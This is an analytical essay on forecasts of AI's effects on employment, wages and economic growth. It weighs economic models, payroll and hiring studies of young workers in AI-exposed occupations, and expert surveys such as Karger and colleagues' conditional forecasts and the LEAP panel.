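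Korinek and Suh note that the human brain can do only a finite amount of computation, which is a reason to expect a maximum. This doesn't help predict when machines would reach it, but it weakens the hope that new tasks will always replace the ones workers lose. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, is new, but it consists of things people have long done, such as deciding what they want, reading a draft and asking for changes. A machine that could already do all of those could do the new job as soon as it appeared. Society could still reserve some work for people, and Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, could keep wages growing.

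### What comparative advantage can and cannot protect

Herbert Simon's argument that comparative advantage would keep people employed holds only if machines are scarce. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, examines what happens as they become abundant. He assumes that computers can do all valuable work at some finite cost, and that the world's total computing power grows without limit.

Suppose computers do the bookkeeping and people grow the food. Bookkeeping expands every year but the food supply does not, so food becomes ever more valuable compared with bookkeeping. Eventually the owners of computers earn more by using some of them to run farms. Restrepo concludes that computers end up doing part or all of every kind of *bottleneck* work, meaning work that must keep expanding for the economy to keep growing, such as energy production and science. People may keep some *supplementary*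 work to themselves, perhaps in hospitality, design or the arts, because the economy can grow without more of it.

Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo wrote only that much of today's work may never be automated. Those jobs would not necessarily pay well. If a computer could do an hour of a designer's work for $5 of compute, no employer would pay a person more than $5 for the same result, so people keep supplementary work only if they charge less than that.

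People would therefore still earn something in Restrepo's model, and he finds that average pay would exceed its level before AGI. But it would stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income would approach zero. The comparison with today's pay also depends on computing power and energy both becoming abundant. When Korinek and Suh add a scarce resource that nobody can produce more of, such as minerals, they find that growth can stall and wages can collapse. (Restrepo is on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though a vanishing share of income for workers is hardly a flattering prediction for an AI company.)

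His own figures suggest this limit is a long way off. He puts the world's peak computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower value, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. Computing capacity has grown roughly a thousandfold every 20 to 30 years since 1980, so computers would need another 30 to 45 years at that pace to match humanity. It could take less time if AI can do a job with much less computation than a brain uses, or if companies keep building data centres faster than before. But the calculation is a reason not to use Restrepo's results to forecast 2030.

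### Explosive growth

In other models, growth accelerates without limit. Karger and colleagues summarise a 2023 review by Philip Trammell and Korinek of models in which AI automates research as well as production. Better technology raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in more machines, which do more research. Suppose this makes the growth rate rise in proportion to output, starting from 2% a year. Output doubles in 25 years, again in the next 12.5 and again in the next 6.25, and becomes infinite in year 50. No real economy can produce infinite output, so something would have to slow growth first. The practical question is whether this would happen before growth became extraordinary or long afterwards.

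Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about explosive growth in 2024 and gave it roughly even odds of happening by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. They listed regulation and physical limits among the reasons it might not happen. Restrepo also assumes that AI does all essential research, but finds no runaway growth, because he takes the growth of compute as given instead of letting higher output speed it up.

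Economists who expect much smaller effects also rely on bottlenecks. As AI makes some products cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and more on things AI has barely touched, so further improvements in the cheaper products add less to overall productivity. Karger and colleagues cite estimates by Francesco Filippucci and colleagues that allow for this effect and put AI's contribution to TFP growth at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year.

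| Result | Assumption that produces it |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu: TFP grows 0.07 points a year faster | AI is worth using for only 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years, and saves 27% of labour costs on them |
| Aghion and Bunel: 0.68 points a year faster | AI can affect 60% of tasks, and computing costs keep falling |
| Korinek and Suh: wages rise forever | There are always enough harder tasks that only people can do |
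| Korinek and Suh: wages collapse | Human tasks have a maximum difficulty and machines reach it |
| Restrepo: wages stop growing and labour's share approaches zero | Computers can do all work at a finite cost, and compute grows without limit at a given pace |
| Trammell and Korinek: growth accelerates without limit | AI automates research too, and the extra output pays for still more research |

None of these models produces an unemployment rate. If Amodei is right about the technology, Korinek and Suh's model predicts a fall in pay. A forecaster would need evidence on minimum wages, benefits and savings to estimate how much of that fall would turn into unemployment.

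### Do economists assume that history will repeat itself?

People have long feared that machines would ruin workers. According to Chicago Booth Review, Queen Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she feared it would reduce her subjects to beggars, and John Maynard Keynes wrote of "technological unemployment" in 1930. Mass unemployment did not follow the knitting machine, and many economists regard this history as good evidence against the same warning about AI.

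In the slides for *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a lecture at JVI, a training institute in Vienna, Korinek explains why the pattern might break. Before industrialisation, land was the scarce input, and wages stagnated because population could grow whenever output did. In the industrial age, people could build more machines but could not quickly produce more workers, so labour became scarce and wages rose. If AI makes labour as easy to reproduce as machinery, the scarcity that raised wages for two centuries will end.

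The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed kept their forecasts close to past trends, citing slow adoption, ageing populations, likely government responses, shortages of infrastructure and the historical record. Most of these reasons would still apply if AI could do every job. A hospital would still have to rewrite its procedures, and a data centre would still have to wait for a power connection. These reasons are good grounds for expecting a slower transition, but they don't show that workers would still have something scarce to sell at the end of it.

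The criticism is also too broad. Korinek, Suh and Restrepo are economists, and they derive falling wages or a vanishing labour share from the same kind of task model that Acemoglu uses. Forecasters rely on history when they choose the model's inputs, as when Aghion and Bunel compare AI with electricity, or when a forecaster assumes that new tasks for people will appear as often as they used to. Critics should challenge those inputs rather than economics as a whole. Korinek himself gives business as usual a probability of more than 10%.

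Someone commissioning a jobs forecast should therefore ask for two calculations. For the low capability estimate, in which people still do most tasks better or more cheaply than machines, economists can use Acemoglu's formula with updated inputs. For the high estimate, they need a model like Korinek and Suh's, in which pay can fall even as output rises sharply. They should report both results rather than average them, because the average would describe neither case.

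## Test the estimates against employment data

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so economists now have four years of employment records to check for the effects their models predict. But other changes that could have reduced hiring affected the same workers at about the same time. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, technology firms slowed their hiring after the pandemic, and much office work had recently moved into people's homes.

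### Compare exposed workers with unexposed ones

The usual method is *difference in differences*. An economist takes the change in employment in occupations with high exposure to AI and subtracts the change in occupations with low exposure:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general recession, cancels out. The remaining difference is AI's effect only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without AI. Nobody can observe that, so economists check whether the trends were parallel before AI arrived and adjust for other factors that might have made the trends diverge.

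Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) made this comparison in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from ADP, a US payroll company. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after November 2022, while in the other three it rose by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

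By this simpler measure, the gap has grown by four points, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. News reports sometimes imply a six-point rise by comparing the 19% with the 13% in the first version of the study, from August 2025. That 13% came from a different calculation, which adjusted for shocks to individual firms.

The 19% also doesn't measure the share of young people who lost their jobs, because a gap can open when workers change occupations. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in unexposed ones, and ten move from the first group to the second. The first group is now 18% smaller than the second, at 90 to 110, although everyone still has a job. Shifts like this may account for part of the real gap, because total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 2%. But employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11%, so young workers did fall behind older ones.

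The total number of jobs involved is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them started in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the whole gap and none of the missing jobs reappeared elsewhere, the loss would be about 1.1% of all jobs. That would be under 2 million jobs if the whole US resembled the sample, whereas Amodei's forecast implies at least 10.2 million more unemployed people.

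Employers shrank this group without dismissing more people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring of exposed young workers fell, and so did the rate at which they left their jobs. The group can shrink this way because it covers only four years of age. About nine in ten of the people who were 22 to 25 in June 2026 were younger than 22 when ChatGPT came out. If firms recruit fewer graduates, the group shrinks as its older members turn 26 and fewer new workers replace them. Any general slowdown in hiring would therefore affect the youngest workers first, even without AI.

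Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a pattern that points to AI and that interest rates would not obviously produce. They used Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks to the AI from those where they mostly work alongside it. Young workers' employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over, but did not fall significantly with working alongside the AI.

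### How well the gap survives other explanations

Critics of the first version immediately proposed other causes, and economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since used firms with records back to 2018 to compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and adjusted for the main alternative explanations. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

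| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 points | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. The measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss effects on office work. But the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall, which is harder for the critics to explain.

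Adjusting for education halves the gap, from −18 to −9, and economists disagree about what that means. If AI is good at exactly what universities teach, adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's own effect, and −18 is the better estimate. If graduates suffered for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, −9 is better. More data of the same kind won't settle the question, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so there is little to compare the exposed graduate occupations with.

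The two groups were not moving in parallel before ChatGPT either. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the early gain by late 2022. The other 17 left exposed young workers below their relative position in 2018 and 2019, so a return to normal can't explain them, though a slower trend that began before ChatGPT still could.

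It is also unclear how far the result applies outside ADP's customers, who are mostly larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with an interval that included zero. The gaps are similar in professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did much better than unexposed ones in the survey. The Census Bureau changed the survey's population weights in 2024, which accounts for part of the difference. For now, the evidence of a gap is good for private office work but weak for the economy as a whole.

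### The case for remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that economists have mistaken the effect of remote work for the effect of AI. Beginners are harder to supervise and train when the team is at home, so a firm with remote staff has a reason to prefer experienced recruits. The jobs that people can do at home are also largely the ones AI can help with. Rankings of 683 occupations by AI exposure and by remote work have a correlation of 0.77.

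Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The junior share of new hires fell by 1.7 percentage points more in occupations one standard deviation higher in remote work, and by 1.3 points more in those one standard deviation higher in AI exposure. When they put both into the same regression, the effect of remote work was still 1.4 points, but the effect of AI shrank to 0.4 and was often indistinguishable from zero.

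The first pair of figures could mislead because AI exposure and remote work are correlated. By a rough calculation, if only remote work mattered, AI exposure would still appear to have an effect of about 0.77 × 1.7 = 1.3 points, which is what Lambert and Schindler found. If only AI exposure mattered, remote work would appear to have an effect of about 0.77 × 1.3 = 1.0 point, well below the 1.7 they measured.

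However, their measures of the two causes are not equally good. The remote-work measure records what employers offered in job advertisements in 2021 and 2022, while the AI measure records what raters thought language models could do. Measuring actual behaviour gives remote work an advantage in the comparison. Lambert and Schindler tested this objection with simulations and with an index of which jobs people could do from home, and in nearly all of these tests remote work was the stronger explanation. They also found that firms that had advertised remote jobs later cut the junior share of their hires by about a percentage point more than similar firms that had not, but they have no equivalent record of which firms use AI.

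Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same remote-work measure and got a different answer, as the table above shows. They think the data explain the difference. ADP records workers' ages and actual employment, whereas Lambert and Schindler's provider infers who is junior from job titles and work histories. The studies also measure different outcomes. The junior *share* of hires can fall when firms recruit more senior people, even if they hire as many beginners as before. In these four countries, firms hired fewer junior people and more senior ones.

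The timing makes remote work a slightly more likely cause of the decline in junior hiring than AI. The economist David Deming, in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, reads Lambert and Schindler's chart as showing that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler date the break to late 2022, though in one of their comparisons junior job advertisements began to decline around 2020. Either date is early for AI, since few firms could have reorganised around a chatbot within weeks of its release. Deming also suggests that the two causes are linked, because remote work turned routine office tasks into files and messages that a machine can read. If he is right, it may not be possible to separate their effects cleanly.

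### Compare firms that use AI with firms that don't

A more direct test than comparing exposure scores is to ask whether junior jobs disappeared at the employers that adopted AI.

A first step is to compare exposed and unexposed workers inside the same firm. If a company loses customers or pays more to borrow, it will probably cut back on both groups, so those shocks are unlikely to explain a gap between them. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues made this comparison, employment of exposed young workers still tended to fall behind, but the size and precision of the estimates varied with the sample and with how they cleaned the data. Because the original 13% came from this type of calculation, that variation is a reason to stop quoting the figure.

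Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger counted US firms as adopters of generative AI if they advertised for staff to integrate it. According to the review of evidence in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), junior employment at those firms fell relative to senior employment, mainly because they hired fewer juniors. But firms that advertise for AI specialists are unusual, and may have been changing their workforces anyway.

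Denmark has much better records. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, covering 11 highly exposed occupations including accountancy, software and teaching. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly official records of each person's pay, hours and employer. The study compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%.

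Employment among young Danes in occupations exposed to AI had declined, as in the US. But workplaces that encouraged AI had not cut young workers' jobs any more than other workplaces had. This is the best single piece of evidence that something other than AI caused most of the decline up to the end of 2024, at least in Denmark. The Danish decline also weakens explanations specific to the US, such as a change in how American firms could deduct software costs from tax.

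AI could still have harmed workers in ways this comparison misses. If one translation agency adopts AI, cuts its prices and takes half of another agency's customers, the jobs disappear at the agency that did not adopt AI. Firms might also stop hiring juniors because they expect to use AI later, in which case adopters and non-adopters would both cut back. The Danish records also end in December 2024, so they cover chatbots but not the agents that followed.

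The Danish study also helps show how much of the time saved turns into job cuts, which most forecasts have to guess. In workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, offered training and had their own chatbots, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks. The earlier unemployment table assumed that employers would turn at least half of the time saved into job cuts, but in Denmark the share was close to zero after two years. However, firms often absorb a small saving without cutting jobs when they would not absorb one five times as large.

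### Total employment and pay

The studies mostly agree about the economy as a whole. In the ADP data, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% for all occupations. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, reported on 14 October 2026 that it had found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). These results are compatible with the finding about young workers, who are too small a group to move the totals much. The monthly household survey also includes too few of them in each occupation to measure a gap precisely.

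Effects have appeared sooner among freelancers, whom clients can stop hiring without laying anyone off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform which found that writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

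The evidence on pay is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs, including starting pay for young recruits. Humlum and Vestergaard's result for Denmark is similar. But Azar, Gine and Sanz-Espín, whose 2025 study Lambert and Schindler cite, estimated from résumés and vacancies that starting pay for junior jobs fell by 6.3% at exposed firms. Payroll records measure earnings better, although ADP's figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Employers rarely cut pay quickly, so steady pay after four years is only weak evidence against the models in which wages eventually collapse.

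### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation for the decline in junior hiring predicts something different from now on.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is the main cause | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI does junior staff's work | The gap is wider at firms that use AI heavily, and grows as AI improves | Each firm's AI use, linked to its payroll |
| Interest rates | The gap narrows after rates fall | Already available; the gap kept widening to June 2026 |
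| Remote work | Firms that bring staff back to the office hire juniors again, whether or not they use AI | Each firm's office attendance, linked to its hiring |
| A general slump in hiring | Exposed young workers recover when hiring does | Payroll records through the next upturn |
| Disrupted schooling | The gap narrows as less affected school years reach the job market | Payroll records by year of birth and education |

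The first row is the most important and the hardest to fill. ADP removes firms' names from its data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't match the firms to records of AI use. They could only compare US states, and found that exposed young workers fared worst in the states where people use Claude most, but those states differ in many other ways. Lambert said in the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* that detailed data on workplace AI adoption are now the priority. Repeating the Danish survey with records from 2026 would be a good start. A large employer could provide better evidence about its own hiring by giving AI agents to randomly chosen offices a year before the others, though this wouldn't show the effect on its competitors' staff.

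For now, a forecaster can reasonably say that AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some American office work, though nobody knows by how much. AI has not caused mass unemployment so far, but the flat totals don't prove that it has had no effect on anybody.

### From the first four years to the next fifteen

Doug Elmendorf, a Harvard economist and former director of the Congressional Budget Office, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs* that AI's effects on the labour market so far have "very little predictive power" for its effects in five, ten or 15 years.

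There are good reasons to agree with him. The gap among young workers grew from 15% to 19% in 11 months. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030. By the same generous calculation as before, that would mean at most 3.5 million missing jobs, about a third of the number needed to reach the low end of Amodei's range. But Amodei isn't extrapolating from this trend, because he expects AI to become able to do most jobs. Early data could even suggest the opposite of what is coming, as rising pay does in Korinek and Suh's model.

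"Very little" may be too strong for the near end of his range. Current data show how fast firms adopt AI and what they do with the time it saves, and those habits will probably still matter in 2028. Employment data can also show that a forecast is going wrong. If unemployment has barely moved by the end of 2028, Amodei's forecast will hold only if the increase he originally spread over as much as five years happens in the remaining 17 months.

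Elmendorf, Karen Dynan of Harvard and Louise Sheiner of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, responded to the uncertainty by writing four scenarios instead of a forecast in a working paper from spring 2026. The mildest has a moderate boost to GDP and little reduction in the number of workers, and the most severe has much faster growth with persistently high unemployment. In one scenario, 3 million people, roughly 2% of the labour force, are out of work because of AI at any given time. The economists compare this with the surge of Chinese imports that cost the US between 1.5 and 2 million jobs from 2000 to 2007. The difference is larger than these figures suggest, because the import figure is a total for the whole period. If each of the 3 million took a year to find work, AI would displace another 3 million people every year.

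The four scenarios have no probabilities attached. Elmendorf told the Harvard Gazette that he thinks significant job losses are "very likely" over the next couple of decades and that most of the people affected will find new work, but he did not tie that view to any one scenario. He compares preparing for the scenarios to buying insurance, which people do without expecting a fire. That reasoning is enough for a government to decide whether to design wage insurance, which would pay laid-off workers part of the difference between their old and new wages, but not how much to spend on it, since a 2% chance of persistently high unemployment calls for a very different budget from a 40% chance. Nobody can score the scenarios afterwards, and the same is true of "We Must Act Now".

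## Ask both professions for conditional forecasts

Unlike Elmendorf and his co-authors, Karger and colleagues collected probabilities for their scenarios. They asked economists and AI specialists how likely each of three AI scenarios was, and what would happen to the US economy if it came true. A user can then combine one profession's probabilities with the other's economic forecasts.

### Three scenarios for 2030

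The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and received answers from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The AI specialists were 27 research and engineering staff at AI companies and 25 policy researchers at US think tanks, so almost half do not build AI systems. Experts earned $100 an hour for a questionnaire that took about eight hours, and they could win $500 for the best written explanations, but no prize depended on accuracy.

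Each scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory.

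A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. The scenarios therefore specify the first two steps between a capable AI system and a lost job, and the forecaster has to estimate diffusion and every step after it.

Anyone who uses the probabilities in late 2026 should ask for new ones. Freelance jobs are messier than the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons, but given Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon, AI may already be close to the programming ability described in the slow scenario.

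### What each group forecast

The probabilities below are averages, and the growth figures are median forecasts of yearly growth in GDP after inflation.

| | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of slow progress | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Probability of moderate progress | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Probability of rapid progress | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |
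| Growth 2025–2029, no scenario assumed | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth if progress is slow | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Growth if progress is moderate | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Growth if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |

The two professions gave almost the same probabilities. Economists thought moderate or rapid progress was more likely than not, but expected growth of only 2.5%. That is still higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Those eight were all between 1.9% and 2.1%.

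The figure is modest partly because economists expected AI to be adopted slowly. Their median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 10% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024. Even with rapid progress, they expected only 24%.

The professions differ more about 2050. In each cell below, the first figure assumes no scenario and the second assumes rapid progress by 2030.

| | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
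|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth 2045–2049 | 2.5% → 3.5% | 3.0% → 5.3% | 2.5% → 4.0% | 3.0% → 4.5% |
| Labour force participation | 58.3% → 55.0% | 59.7% → 54.0% | 58.2% → 54.6% | 60.0% → 58.0% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% → 6.0% | 5.0% → 8.0% | 5.0% → 5.7% | 4.8% → 6.0% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth | 75.0% → 80.0% | 75.0% → 80.1% | 74.5% → 75.0% | 75.0% → 80.0% |

The two professions differ mainly in their highest forecasts, which the medians don't show. For growth in the late 2040s after rapid AI progress, the lowest quarter of forecasts were 3.0% or less among economists and 3.1% or less among AI specialists. The top quarter were at least 4.5% among economists and at least 10% among AI specialists. A large minority of AI specialists therefore expect growth so fast that very few economists predict it, while the other specialists' forecasts are similar to those of economists.

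Economists expected unemployment of only 6% in 2050 but a large fall in participation, which means they expected many people to stop looking for work. Participation is 4.2 points lower in their rapid scenario than in their slow one. That is 11 million of about 270 million American adults, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million lost jobs. This is close to the smallest rise in unemployment that would fit Amodei's forecast, but he expects the losses two decades earlier and expects the people who lose their jobs to be counted as unemployed.

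The 10 million figure does not isolate AI's effect. The Congressional Budget Office projects labour force participation of about 62% in 2050, whereas these economists expected 59.2% even if AI progress is slow. Either they were more pessimistic than the Office about ageing and other trends, or their slow scenario already included some losses to AI.

The survey also helps with the dispute between Amodei and LeCun, because it indicates that the pace of AI isn't the only reason economists reject Amodei's forecast. Even assuming rapid progress, the typical economist expected 6.0% unemployment in 2030, well below Amodei's minimum of 10%, and gave a one-in-ten chance to 9.9% or more. AI specialists expected 7.0%, with a one-in-ten chance of 10.8% or more. Amodei may expect such AI well before the end of 2030, which would leave more time for job losses, but most respondents evidently also doubt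 that capable AI would raise unemployment so quickly.

Respondents were much less sure about a world with rapid progress. The typical economist's 80% range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for that scenario and found about a one-in-seven chance that labor force participation would fall from 62% today to below 45% by 2050. A government that planned only for the median forecast of 55% would ignore the risk of a much larger fall.

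Economists' forecasts for particular occupations are a useful check on exposure scores. Economists most often expected growth by 2030 in personal services, personal care and health, and decline among clerks, machine operators and assemblers. But Karger and colleagues found no relationship between these forecasts and Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. Exposure may be a poor guide to which occupations will shrink, or economists may be poor at forecasting by occupation, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

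Similar forecasts did not lead to support for similar policies. Economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy on the list, but only 14% of them supported it, compared with 57% of the public. They preferred retraining, which 72% supported. Anyone commissioning a forecast should therefore ask experts separately what effect they expect a policy to have and what they think of it.

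### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

Published forecasts are much further apart than the survey's medians. They range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists many of them, including an extra 1.5 points a year from economists at Goldman Sachs in March 2023 and 2.8 points from Martin Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek two months later. People in the AI industry often forecast much higher growth. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports that Amodei thinks AI could push growth to 10–15% a year and that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks it could reach 30%.

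Cunningham concluded that forecasters mostly agree about how an economy would respond to a given level of AI, but disagree about how soon AI will reach that level. If he is right, better forecasts of AI capabilities would resolve most of the dispute. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are.

They fitted a curve to each economist's low, middle and high forecasts and then pooled the curves. Imagine picking an economist at random, and then picking one of the growth rates that she considers possible for 2025–2029. If you did this many times, the growth rates would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. They would vary for four reasons:

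| Why the growth rates vary | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth even if she knows which AI scenario will happen | 78.7% |
| Economists disagree with one another about growth in the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Economists disagree with one another about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The rest comes from disagreement between economists, nearly all of it about economics (16.1% of the variance) rather than AI (0.3%).

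The 0.3% is easier to understand in points of growth. By a rough calculation, economists' probabilities of rapid progress typically differ from the average by about 8 percentage points, and they expect growth to be about 1 point higher if progress is rapid. Disagreement about the pace of AI progress therefore shifts their growth forecasts by about 0.08 points (0.08 × 1), while disagreement about what happens within a scenario shifts them by about 0.6 points.

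If everyone instead expected rapid progress to raise growth by 20 points, the same disagreement about its probability would shift their forecasts by 1.6 points, and Cunningham would be right. A dispute about AI therefore matters more when people expect AI to change the economy more. The method can produce either result. In a hypothetical example from Karger and colleagues, two forecasters give rapid progress probabilities of 40% and 10% and expect it to raise growth by several points, so most of their disagreement is about AI.

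Economists' median growth forecasts for 2045–2049, weighted by the probabilities they gave each scenario, average 2.59%. Using the AI specialists' probabilities instead raises the average to 2.61%, while using the specialists' growth forecasts with the economists' probabilities raises it to 3.64%. In this sample, the two professions disagree about how AI will affect the economy but hardly at all about how fast AI will progress.

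### How well the conclusion holds up

The calculation merges slow and moderate AI progress into one scenario. Economists disagreed most about the probability of slow progress. A quarter of them put it at 17% or less and another quarter at 60% or more. The calculation therefore counts this disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. The error is probably small, because median growth differs by only 0.6 points between slow and moderate progress. A rough correction would move less than 2% of the variance from economics to AI, leaving about 14% for economics and 2% for AI.

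The rapid scenario also has no upper limit. One respondent might imagine AI that is slightly better than people at most tasks, and another AI that is vastly better at everything. If they forecast growth of 3% and 10%, their disagreement is about AI's capabilities. Karger and colleagues accept that this could weaken their conclusion, but they think the effect is small. The written explanations suggest that respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

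The dates are a more serious problem. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the near-term growth forecasts cover 2025 to 2029. AI that arrives in 2030 can't raise growth in 2027, so the scenarios were bound to make little difference. The forecasts for 2045–2049 avoid this problem, and disagreement about economics still accounts for 19.4% of the variance there, compared with 0.3% for disagreement about AI. But the scenarios don't describe AI after 2030, so two economists who agree about 2030 may forecast different growth for 2045–2049 because they expect different AI by then. The calculation would again count that as disagreement about economics.

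The sample is another weakness. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited (3%) completed the survey. Invitations went to every winner of the Nobel prize in economics and to 200 of the most highly ranked economists at US institutions, but the final sample included only two well-known economists. The economists who answered were younger, less often published in leading journals and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers by experience and continent, with little effect, but this reweighting can't correct for whatever made these people willing to spend eight hours on a questionnaire about AI.

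Respondents also saw charts of past growth and employment while they answered. Karger and colleagues suggest that this may have kept forecasts too close to the past. If so, the charts would also have favoured their conclusion, because forecasts tied to the same history differ less between scenarios, which makes disagreement about AI look less important.

The survey is good evidence that economists like these disagree mainly about economics, and the AI specialists' answers follow the same pattern. It does not refute Cunningham's claim about the published forecasts he collected. People who expect growth of 30% are probably imagining AI well beyond the minimum for the rapid scenario, and the sample seems to have included few of them.

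### LEAP and the Clark Center

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year series of monthly surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also worked on Karger and colleagues' study. In February 2026, the institute asked 231 LEAP experts a shorter version of the same questions. The panel's economists were more senior. When the panel began, 79% of them were professors, and half had at least 2,200 citations.

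| Median answers, LEAP, February 2026 | Probability of rapid progress | Growth 2025–2029 if rapid | Growth 2045–2049 if rapid | Participation in 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 20% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 55% |
| AI industry and policy specialists | 23% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 52% |
| Computer scientists | 15% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 50% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 56% |

The median probability of rapid progress was 20% among LEAP's economists and 10% among economists in the main survey. LEAP's later date may explain some of the difference, since most answers to the main survey could have come months earlier, but so may its different sample. Both groups still forecast growth of 2.5% for 2025–2029 when they assumed no scenario. Those matching forecasts may be consistent with the different probabilities, because on the main survey's figures, moving 10 percentage points of probability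 from slow to rapid progress adds only 0.13 percentage points of growth.

Of the groups in either survey, the computer scientists are the closest to machine-learning researchers. They thought rapid progress less likely than the economists did, but expected larger effects if it happened. If technical experts simply overrated their own technology, we would expect them to think rapid progress more likely. The combination also suggests that their higher growth forecasts depend on views about the economy, where their training gives them no particular advantage. But there were only 51 computer scientists, so the difference in probability could easily be chance.

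Agreement between the two surveys makes it less likely that an odd sample of economists produced the main results. The problems with wording remain, because LEAP used the same scenarios.

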